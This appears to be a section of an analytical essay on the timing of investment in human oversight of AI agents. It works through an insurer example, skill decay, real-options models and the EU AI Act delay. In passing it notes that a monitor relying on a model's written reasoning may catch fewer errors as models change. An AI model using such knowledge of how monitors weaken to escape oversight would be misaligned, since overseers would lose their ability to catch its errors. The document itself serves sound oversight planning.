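*h* = *γ*(1 − *π*) / [*φℓ*(*π*) + *γ*(1 − *π*)]

The table applies it to four kinds of learning, again with *φ* = *γ*. The constant 0.25 in the third row is only an illustration.

| What people learn from | *ℓ*(*π*) | Share needed at *π* = 30% | At *π* = 10% | At *π* = 1% |
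|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of failures and working AI | *π*(1 − *π*) | 77% | 91% | 99% |
| Failures alone | *π* | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| The same mixture, plus steady learning from other work | 0.25 + *π*(1 − *π*) | 60% | 73% | 79% |
| Working alongside AI that functions | 1 − *π* | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, better AI doesn't raise the required share, so the rise towards 100% depends on an assumption about how people learn. Colonoscopy figures can't show whether that assumption is right. The formula also applies to each worker, not to the whole workload, so an insurer that needs only two people who can settle claims by hand can give all the practice to those two.

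It can also create occasions to learn:

- **Working first, then looking.** Singh and colleagues mention rules under which people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer, or handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to it.
- **Planted errors**, which also give reviewers a reason to stay attentive. If agents fail on 1% of claims and the insurer plants errors in another 9%, reviewers meet failures about 10% of the time. In the basic formula, the required share drops from 99% to 91%. This assumes that a planted error teaches as much as a real one. Spotting a wrong figure may teach little about settling the whole claim without an agent.
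- **Simulators.** Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the variety of routine work.

Some regulators already require regular practice. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. These rules measure activity, which is easy for an employer to record but doesn't prove that the person is still good at the task. Gan and Gan suggest also testing people regularly, without AI, on cases with known answers.

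Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people must do 20% of their tasks without AI. Capability ended up 92% higher than in their baseline, where people worked without AI only when it failed, about 5% of the time. The 20% share is far below 91% because people in this model learn from any practice, whether or not the AI would have failed. The model's parameters are weakly supported, though. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in medicine from the single fall in the colonoscopy study, and they acknowledge that such estimates leave no data to test the model.

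At the insurer, a 20% rule would mean that reviewers work one day a week without AI. For ten reviewers, this would cost up to $132,000 a year in staff time, minus the value of the claims they settled by hand. Two and a half years of practice would cost about as much as recruiting and training the team once.

Park and colleagues also predict that skill is very slow to rebuild once it is nearly gone, because in their equations people learn by drawing on what they already know. With the same practice, someone with 5% of full skill would learn less than a quarter as fast as someone with 50%. Their conclusion that recovery would take longer than institutions can plan for seems too strong, because employers regularly train beginners, whose skill starts near zero. But beginners usually learn from experienced colleagues, and an insurer that had lost all its adjusters would have nobody to teach new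 ones.

### How a better AI reviewer can weaken the reserve

Singh and colleagues assume that human skill is useful only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan consider people who also add information while an automated checker is working, such as adjusters helped by an AI reviewer. In that case, a better checker makes human skill less useful day to day, so the organisation has less reason to maintain it.

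In one simulation, three organisations differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each chooses how much practice and training to pay for and bears the full harm of any errors its checkers miss.

| Quality of checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | Detected when the checker first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
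| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker hasn't made a mistake by its own standards. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% for the one with the worst checker, and its total costs are lower. It does worse only when the checkers fail, missing 41.3% of errors against 23.0%. An insurer that can safely hold payments for a week might accept that, but a hospital that has to keep treating patients might instead set a minimum detection rate for periods without the checker. In the simulation, a 50% minimum raised total costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and didn't raise them for the other two.

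Organisations can also respond to a failure by flagging more work. When the organisation with the best checker let its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, it caught 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, although the checker was no more skilled. The insurer could flag more payments on the first day of an outage, but more customers would then wait for payments that were sound.

Retraining takes longer. If a share *q* of skill survives each period, and new training takes *L* periods to have any effect, an organisation that needs skill *K*\* throughout a failure has to begin it with

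*K* = *K*\* / *q*<sup>*L* − 1</sup>

In Gan and Gan's example, 10% of skill fades each period and training helps only from the fourth period after the failure begins, so the organisation needs 1.37 times *K*\* at the start. Recruitment and training take the insurer six months, so it would need 1.69 times *K*\* if skill faded by 10% a month, and 1.11 times if it faded by 2%. Nobody has measured how fast claims reviewers lose skill. The insurer could estimate the rate for its own reviewers by testing them without AI, leaving some of them without practice, and testing them again several months later.

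All these results come from a model with chosen parameters and rest on the assumption that the organisation notices when its checker fails. If the checker stopped recognising one kind of error and nobody noticed, the damage could be greater because nobody would call on the reserve.

### Who will train the next reviewers?

The insurer's plan to train a reviewer in six months assumes that it can recruit people who already understand motor claims. Those people learned by handling simple claims, the first work the agents take over. Catalini and colleagues expect the automation of junior jobs to reduce the supply of future verifiers, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Each employer has an incentive to leave the training to others, because trained staff can move to another employer.

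In early evidence from Anthropic's own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that since early 2025, the junior share of technical staff had fallen from 21% to 14%, and the junior share of technical hires from 27% to 9%. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

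Anthropic may have hired as many juniors as before, even though their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. The company tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring grew. If that hiring also tripled, the number of juniors hired stayed the same. But few companies grow that fast, and a similar fall at an insurer with steady staffing would mean far fewer juniors.

The need for experienced judgement hasn't shrunk at the same rate. Wilmers and colleagues found that reading everything their AI agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their working week, and that managers now look more for autonomy and judgement when they hire. Anthropic is also moving people out of at-risk jobs, which it identifies with an early warning system. But redeployment doesn't replace the missing beginners. Wilmers and colleagues write, in a passage quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes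 recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, that protection for existing employees does nothing for "those not hired to begin with".

Radiology shows how badly a forecast can go wrong when training takes years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if programs had turned away a class in 2016, hospitals would have been missing those radiologists from about 2021.

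Hospitals kept hiring radiologists anyway. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400, while also using AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. These figures show that stopping training in 2016 would have made an existing shortage worse. They don't show how many radiologists hospitals would need if AI were more capable, because demand for scans grew over the same years and radiologists do much besides reading images.

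The insurer can train reviewers in less time, but the arithmetic is similar. If a fifth of its ten reviewers leave each year, it needs two replacements a year. If a beginner needs three years of claims work before reviewing alone, the insurer has to keep about six in training or hire people its competitors have trained. Pausing the hiring of beginners for two years would save money immediately and cause no shortage for three years, because the six already in training would keep qualifying. The insurer would then be two reviewers short in the fourth year and four short from the fifth. By then several more models will have come out, and the insurer may have given them the claims that only experienced adjusters can judge.

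## What is the case for waiting until models are more mature?

The insurer can also wait to decide until it has seen the next model. The head of operations could argue for waiting on stronger grounds than the hope of fewer mistakes.

Whatever the insurer buys now may soon be useless. METR's January 2026 test suite became too easy for the best models within four months, and a claims-review tool that takes six months to build could be out of date before anyone uses it. In *The AI Investment Paradox*, the technology writer Steve Sammartino warns that companies that build their own AI tools will probably see an off-the-shelf version appear during the work or soon afterwards. He counts more than 400 updates from OpenAI in under three years, about 150 of them substantial. He still recommends investing, because companies learn by doing so, but he doesn't estimate what the learning is worth.

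A later tool may also be cheaper. A supplier that sells to a hundred insurers can spread its development costs across them, and an insurer that buys late can copy procedures that others paid to develop.

Her best argument is probably that the insurer doesn't yet know which failures to look for. It could train ten good people on time and within budget, and still find that it had taught them to look for the wrong mistakes.

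### Why a profitable investment can be worth postponing

Economists studied this problem long before AI. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. For $800, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there.

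At 10% interest, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now gives an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit in today's money is $386. Waiting costs the firm $100 in sales this year. In return, it has a 50% chance of avoiding a factory that would cost $800 and earn only $500 from then on, which is worth $150 on average. If it does build, it pays a year later, which is worth another $36. The net gain from waiting is therefore $86.

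If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because waiting would lose it more in sales than it gained. The firm should also ignore the $86 value of waiting if it won't be able to build later, for example because a competitor is about to take the only place in the market.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, analyse a project whose value changes at random all the time. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. When the cost is fixed, the firm should invest once the benefits reach this multiple of it:

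*β* / (*β* − 1)

Here *β* is the positive solution of

*i* = ½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *αβ*

In this equation, *i* is the interest rate, *σ* is the yearly standard deviation of the project's value and *α* is its average yearly growth. An example in the working-paper version, McDonald and Siegel (1982), has 2% interest, a standard deviation of about 14% and no growth, which makes both *β* and the multiple equal to 2. If a project is worth exactly what it costs, investing today would earn the firm nothing, but the right to invest later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

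These figures depend heavily on the trend in the project's value. If that value falls by 5% a year on average, the right to invest later is worth only 6.3 cents per dollar, and the multiple drops to about 1.2. If better models steadily reduce the value of checking, the insurer shouldn't wait for benefits to reach twice the cost. A team that is barely worth hiring today will probably be worth less next year.

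McDonald and Siegel also consider a project that can suddenly become worthless, for example because somebody introduces a better version. They find that a higher risk of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate, which makes waiting less valuable. The head of operations wants to wait because tools go out of date, but if every new model brings the same risk, the insurer learns nothing about that risk by waiting a year. The risk makes the tool worth less both now and later. Waiting helps when it will settle some doubt, as it does with the price change in Pindyck's example.

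### A rule for two periods

In a hypothetical example, an insurer spends *I* to build a review tool, which prevents a loss of *B* in the first period, after running costs. The next model makes the tool obsolete with probability *q*. If it does, the insurer can still reuse a share *r* of its investment, perhaps because the reference claims also work for the next tool. If the tool is still useful, it prevents a further loss of *S*. We assume that *S* is greater than *I*, so an insurer that had waited would then build the tool.

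The value of building now is

*B* − *I* + *q·r·I* + (1 − *q*)·*S*

and the value of waiting is

(1 − *q*)·(*S* − *I*)

Subtracting the second from the first removes *S*. The insurer should build now when

*B* > *q*(1 − *r*)*I*

The right-hand side is the amount the insurer can expect to waste by building early. If *I* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *r* is zero, building early is worthwhile only if it averts a loss of more than 5 in the first period.

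If the cost falls to *I*₂ by the second period, an insurer that waits also saves the difference whenever it goes on to build. The rule becomes

*B* > *q*(1 − *r*)*I* + (1 − *q*)(*I* − *I*₂)

With a later cost of 6, the threshold rises from 5 to 7.

| Case | *q* | *r* | Cost now | Cost later | Build now if *B* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Price falls | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
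| Most of the tool is reusable | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Price falls and most is reusable | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Obsolescence is unlikely | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Obsolescence is almost certain | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The case for waiting is strong for a monitor tuned to one model and weak for a log of agents' actions, even if both cost the same.

The rule assumes that the doubt disappears after one period. Suppose instead that every new model has a 50% chance of making the tool obsolete, and that the tool averts a loss of 4 per period. The tool would then last two periods on average and avert losses of 8, less than its cost of 10. The insurer would get the same result every period and would be right never to build the tool, but this would amount to rejecting the tool rather than waiting to build it.

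### Wages are not a sunk cost

Pindyck notes that the costs of hiring, training and firing can make an investment in new workers partly irreversible. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) also covers decisions to add both staff and equipment. The insurer can stop paying its reviewers' salaries, so the argument for waiting applies to its spending on tools, recruitment and training, but not to those salaries.

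The net value of the ten reviewers' checks already accounts for their pay of $660,000 a year. The insurer could waste the $330,000 it costs to recruit and train them and the $110,000 it costs to dismiss them. If there is a 50% chance that it won't need them next year, the team has to produce a net benefit of at least $220,000 in the first year to justify hiring now.

Spread over 33,000 checks a year, that adds about $7 to the $20 cost of a check, or about $13 if training takes up the first six months. This raises the break-even defect rate from 1.6% to 2.0%, or to 2.5% with the six-month delay. The increase still doesn't justify waiting to check claims that agents get wrong 5% of the time, but it could justify waiting for claims with an error rate of around 2%.

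An insurer that also treated a year's pay as sunk would add about $17 to the cost of each check instead of $7, and would postpone some worthwhile hiring.

### Buying a technology that keeps improving

In *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984), Balcer and Lippman study a firm that expects several improvements in a technology but doesn't know when they will come. The firm should buy the best version available once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. If a long time passes without an improvement, buying a version it had turned down earlier may become profitable. The insurer is unlikely to benefit from such a lull, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November.

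*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys many similar models. In one by Weiss, firms are more likely to wait when they expect a larger improvement. Farzin and colleagues find that a firm that can adopt only once should wait longer than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests. Doraszelski shows that the same is true of a firm that can switch technologies a limited number of times, which is closer to the insurer's position.

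Other models concern a buyer who doesn't know whether a technology works. In a 1982 model by Jensen, a firm receives free news about the technology in each period, updates its estimate of how likely the technology is to be profitable, and adopts it once the estimate is high enough. Suppose 70% of reports about a good review tool are favourable, compared with 30% for a poor one, and the insurer initially thinks the tool is equally likely to be good or poor. If four of the first five reports are favourable, the probability that the tool is good rises from 50% to about 93%. A short wait can therefore remove much of the insurer's doubt if news keeps arriving.

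But someone has to use the tool before anyone can report on it. Hoppe describes a model by Mariotti in which the first firm to adopt a technology reveals its quality to all the others, so every firm would prefer another to go first. The model leaves some chance that no firm ever adopts the technology. Insurers that all wait for each other's results could also end up never adopting the tool.

Hoppe's example of a long delay is the basic oxygen furnace, a major steelmaking advance that dates from 1949. No large American producer adopted it until 1964, and it accounted for 12.2% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% in 1980. Doraszelski argues that producers may have had good reason to wait until the furnace was sufficiently advanced, even though it later became so widely used. An insurer that waits for more mature models could find it just as hard to tell, even years later, whether waiting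 was right.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, September 2026) gives the firm a third choice, which is to run a pilot. The paper is a theoretical analysis of when companies should adopt AI. It doesn't discuss oversight separately, and its numbers are illustrative. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments that the subject affects.

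A company in the model earns *A·k·m* per period from using AI. *A* is the importance of the task, *k* is the company's skill at using AI and *m* is the quality of the AI. By the second period, the best AI available has improved from *m* to *M*, but nobody knows in advance by how much. The company has three choices in the first period:

- **Deploy.** It pays a sunk cost *I*, starts earning at once and learns from using the system. In the second period, its system has a quality of only *m* + *ρ*(*M* − *m*), where *ρ* is the share of later progress that an installed system captures.
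- **Wait.** It spends and earns nothing. Once it has seen *M*, it deploys if that would be profitable.
- **Pilot.** It pays a small cost and earns nothing yet, but its skill *k* increases. It then has the same choice as a company that waited.

If *ρ* is 1, the company can swap in each new model without rebuilding anything around it. If *ρ* is 0, it has to pay for the installation again to gain anything from later models.

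Tewari calculates the value of each choice in several cases where today's AI has a quality of 1, deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12.

| Expected quality of later AI | *ρ* | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
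| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

Faster progress can make a company less willing to commit, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox". By Tewari's formula, deployment is the best choice if the share *ρ* is at least 48% when the company expects a quality of 1.8, but *ρ* has to be at least 73% when it expects 2.4. Later AI is worth more in the second case, so a company stuck with an old system loses more. The paradox doesn't hold everywhere, because at an expected quality of 1.4 *ρ* has to be at least 66%, which is higher than at 1.8.

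Greater uncertainty about progress also favours waiting and piloting, even if the average is the same. A company that hasn't committed can take advantage of a good outcome and decline to deploy after a bad one. In Tewari's model, the value of deploying now depends only on the average, so greater uncertainty doesn't raise it.

Waiting without a pilot isn't the best choice in any row of the table. In this example, it would be the best choice if the company expected slow progress and *ρ* were low, because neither a pilot nor a deployment would repay its cost. With faster progress, the skill that a company gains from a pilot is worth more. The head of operations expects fast progress, so Tewari's model would support her reluctance to commit but not a decision to do nothing. This result depends on the values Tewari chose for how much a company learns from a pilot and what the pilot costs.

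### What changes when the investment is in oversight

In Tewari's model, better AI always makes a deployed system more valuable, but it can raise or lower the value of oversight. The insurer therefore can't plan oversight from a forecast of AI quality alone.

An installed oversight tool can also get worse as models change. Tewari assumes that *ρ* is never below zero, so an installed tool always works at least as well as it did at first. But a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning may catch fewer errors when the next model's reasoning is less informative. A negative *ρ* would represent this. If *ρ* were −0.2 in the second row of the table, the value of deploying would fall from −0.098 to −0.402. For tools that get worse in this way, the case for waiting is stronger than in Tewari's model.

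The case for waiting is weaker for most other parts of an oversight function. In Tewari's model, a company that waits has no AI system, so nothing can go wrong. An insurer that postpones oversight may already have agents settling claims, and it bears the cost of their errors while it waits. Tewari also assumes that the company cares only about average results, which is reasonable for small, unrelated mistakes but less so for a fault that affects thousands of payments at once.

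Tewari's advice on pilots applies well to oversight. He recommends testing things that will still matter after the model changes, such as which exceptions need human judgement and how to measure the quality of results. For the insurer, the timed trial of 100 reference claims described earlier would test both, for roughly $2,100 in pay. The insurer could lose $440,000 by hiring and dismissing the wrong team, so the trial would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that loss by half a percentage point. Tewari also warns that a pilot can become a permanent expense unless the company decides beforehand which results would lead it to expand the project and which to stop it.

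### How the EU postponed its oversight duties

The European Union recently decided to wait. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, includes human oversight duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, education and the administration of justice. This group probably doesn't include the insurer's motor claims agents, but it would include software that screens its job applicants.

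*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the duties under Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

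Under draft European Commission guidelines, a system can remain high-risk despite human involvement if the person can't in practice overturn the result. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues that regulators will find this ability hard to verify because they can see that a company has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person would catch an error. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. The experimenters attributed 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI help to excessive trust in the AI.

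Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated the delay from a larger package so that it would take effect before the August deadline. It took effect on 27 July. According to Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

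Supporters of the delay argued that companies didn't yet know exactly what to build. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, as saying that standards and guidelines had to be ready first and that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". Pala reports that industry and member states also doubted whether companies and regulators would be ready. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the technology lawyer Joerg Heidrich calls the delay inevitable because the August date was practically impossible to meet.

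The two-period rule supports part of this argument. A company that designs its oversight before the standards exist may have to redo the work, so *q* is high and *r* may be low. However, the new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in 2027.

Critics focused on what would happen in the meantime. Soares (2026) reported their objections in April, before the final vote, in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The Act generally doesn't apply to systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless someone later changes them substantially. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said a hiring system sold before December 2027 could therefore stay outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early.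 Systems intended for public authorities would still have to comply from the end of 2030.

Some critics also questioned the motive. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted the Commission's meetings in 2025 and found that 69% were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures suggest that companies had better access, but don't show whether the concern about missing standards was mistaken.

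Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they gave the EU more time without fixing the rules.

The critics' point about existing systems is the most relevant to other organisations. In the two-period rule, the organisation that saves money by waiting also bears the losses. Under the EU's delay, companies save money, while job applicants may be harmed by a faulty hiring system. The insurer's savings could likewise come partly at the expense of customers whom its agents underpay. The insurer should count those customers' losses in *B*, even if few of them complain.

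### When waiting is sound

Waiting is easiest to defend when the losses in the meantime are limited, and the insurer can often limit them by restricting its agents. If it lets them settle only small claims, where a missed defect costs $500 instead of $2,000, each review at today's 5% error rate loses about $4 instead of gaining $48. The insurer can then postpone hiring reviewers for those claims while people continue to settle the larger ones. It also needs a daily limit on total payments, so that a repeated fault can't add up to a large loss.

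McDonald and Siegel introduce their argument with a plan for a canal through the Everglades, where construction would do permanent damage and delay would not. With AI, waiting could do the permanent damage, and the case for delay would then be much weaker.

The insurer should also be able to name what it expects to learn and when. The next model's results on the reference claims would be a good reason to wait a few weeks, because they would show which mistakes remain. A general hope that AI will mature could justify waiting forever, because it has no date. While waiting, the insurer still needs to update its reference claims and check a small random sample of its agents' work, or it won't learn much.

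Finally, the insurer needs enough time to build oversight after it stops waiting. Its reviewers take six months to recruit and train, so it has to start recruiting at least six months before it gives its agents riskier claims. A company that needs a similar team for a high-risk system by 2 December 2027 should start recruiting by early June 2027. Beginners who need three years of claims work before they can review alone can't be ready by then, even if the company hires them today.

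## What is the case for building oversight now?

Some of the harm from building oversight too late is permanent. An insurer can ask a customer to return an overpayment, but it can't recall 10,000 medical reports that an AI agent has sent to the wrong address. The case for waiting is mainly about money that an organisation can't get back if it builds too early. Economists have studied how to weigh these two kinds of irreversible loss.

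### When waiting does the permanent damage

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed the choice between developing a piece of wild land and preserving it. The development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wild land.

Suppose a piece of land will be worth 10 in the future if it is developed, and either 0 or 16, with equal probability, if it is left wild. The wild land is worth 8 on average, so a planner who compares averages will develop it. A planner who waits can develop it later if the wild land turns out to be worth 0, and keep it wild if it turns out to be worth 16. Waiting is worth 13 on average, so developing now is worthwhile only if it brings an immediate benefit of more than 3.

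Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general result. If *P* is the later value of preserved land and *D* the later value of developed land, the gain from keeping the choice open is

E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

Here E means the average over possible outcomes. This gain, called quasi-option value, is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the planner being risk-averse.

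The same reasoning applies when failing to act does harm. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that pollution may ruin for good. If the authorities control the pollution and later learn that the lake was safe, they can lift the controls, but controls can't revive a lake that has already died. Likewise, an insurer that bars its AI agents from sending medical reports can lift the ban next year, but it can't undo a leak.

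### Two arguments that pull in opposite directions

Fisher shows that quasi-option value is mathematically the same as the value of postponing an investment, although the irreversible step differs. It is paying for the factory when a firm decides whether to build one, and destroying the land when a planner decides whether to develop it. An oversight decision can involve both kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on a monitor tuned to one model is hard to recover because the monitor, like the fishing boats the OECD cites, can't readily be put to another use. A leak that the monitor would have stopped can't be undone either.

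*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) combines both in one example. A government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will change to $10 or $30, with equal probability. At 4% interest, acting now is worth $500 million more than it costs. The government could instead wait ten years and act only if the figure rises to $30.

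| Pollution that fades each year | Damage per ton after ten years | Saved by waiting | Lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | $1.33 billion | $0.99 billion | Wait |

Waiting saves the same amount in every row because it postpones the spending and may avoid it altogether. In the second row, acting now is the better choice because the pollution lasts longer.

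In the last two rows, waiting becomes more attractive even though the worst case is worse than before. A government that waits will still act in ten years if the damage turns out to be high, and will have avoided spending $2 billion if it turns out to be zero. So greater uncertainty about future AI isn't in itself a reason to build oversight early. A worse worst case does favour early action when nothing else improves to offset it, because average damage then rises.

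Economists haven't found that either effect is always larger. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) reports Charles Kolstad's result that faster learning is a reason to pollute less now if pollution controls have no sunk cost. If part of their cost is sunk, uncertainty can justify either more or less pollution now. *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (Sims) notes that the sunk-cost effect is often larger, which is a reason for caution about using irreversible harm as a general argument for early spending.

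What decides the matter is how large each loss is and how long it lasts. As Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes, any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs only one way. It is more useful to estimate how quickly a harm fades. In Pindyck's model, damage that costs *D* a year at first and fades at a rate *δ* has a total cost of

*D* / (*r* + *δ*)

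where *r* is the interest rate. With 10% interest, damage that starts at $8,000 a year costs $8,000 in total if it fades at a rate of 90% a year, and $80,000 if it never fades.

Whether damage fades or is permanent can reverse the decision. Suppose a review tool costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete, which would make it worthless. Under the two-period rule, the insurer should build it now if it prevents more than $50,000 of loss in the first period. The fading damage is well below that threshold, while the permanent damage is above it.

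Most mistakes in motor claims do little lasting harm, because the insurer can correct a payment. The harm from leaked medical records lasts, and so might the harm from a false accusation of fraud that other insurers can see. The irreversibility argument therefore supports early controls on only a few of the insurer's tasks. It matters more to a developer whose agents can reach other organisations' systems.

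### Which work belongs early

In a 2014 essay, Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked when people should do different kinds of work to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He gave one reason to do such work later and four to do it earlier.

**Nearsightedness** is the one consideration that favours late work. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help against it. Someone might spend a decade on the wrong risk, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research could be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it early. This is the most serious form of the objection that early work is often misdirected, and the head of operations makes the same point about her ten reviewers.

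The nearsightedness objection applies much less to her budget, because Ord was writing about work whose benefits come decades later, while oversight of agents that are already running helps immediately. With the values in the earlier examples, ten trained reviewers prevent about $132,000 a month more in losses than they cost. They would cover the $440,000 cost of hiring and later dismissing them in little more than three months, even if the next model then made all their training useless. The objection is much stronger against training people now for claims that the agents don't yet handle.

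**Course setting** means finding out whether the work is heading in the right direction. The earlier someone corrects a wrong course, the longer everyone benefits. For the insurer, this means measuring which claims its agents get wrong. If its reviewers are checking the wrong claims, each month it takes to find out wastes up to $55,000 in pay. The misdirection objection hardly applies here, because the purpose of this work is to detect misdirection, though the insurer has to repeat the measurement for each new model.

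**Self-improvement** covers education, better organisation and other lasting gains in ability. A gain that comes sooner is useful for longer. Ord includes only improvements that need little upkeep. This excludes part of the insurer's training, because reviewers lose their fallback skill without practice. Clear rules about who may stop the agents fit better, and they are hard to misdirect because they don't depend on the model.

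**Growth** means work that brings in more people or money later. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. An insurer can't expect its reviewers to recruit a hundred others, because its budget limits how many it can employ. An experienced adjuster can still train beginners, which is a weaker form of growth. But if the insurer trains them to look for the wrong mistakes, more reviewers will repeat the same error.

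**Serial depth** is the need to finish one step before starting the next, as when builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before the floor above. Ord was least certain about this consideration, and the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most, though that is long for an employer. The insurer has to record what its agents do before it can find their typical errors, and find those errors before it can teach people to catch them. Hiring twice as many people won't halve the time. However, a mistake in the first step carries into the later ones, so the early steps should serve more than one plan.

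Ord generally advised building flexible resources early and doing specific work later, except for specific work that shows where to go next. The insurer's reference claims and its knowledge of liability law are flexible in this sense, but a monitor tuned to the current model is not.

### Preparing in case the need comes early

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds a reason to do more specific work early. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. If it arrives soon, only the people working now can help, so each extra unit of their work makes more difference than if AI arrives late, after many people have had time to prepare.

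He assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done, so an extra unit is worth 1/*x* when the total is *x*. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is then the product of three ratios:

- how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival
- how well-aimed today's work is for the early case compared with the late one
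- how much total work the late case will receive compared with the early one

Researchers at Cotton-Barratt's institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios in his first model. Their product is 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. In his second model, work done today also attracts more work later, and work aimed at late arrival came out about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions. Each ratio had only five to eight estimates, which varied so much that the first model could give any answer from about 0.12 to 153.

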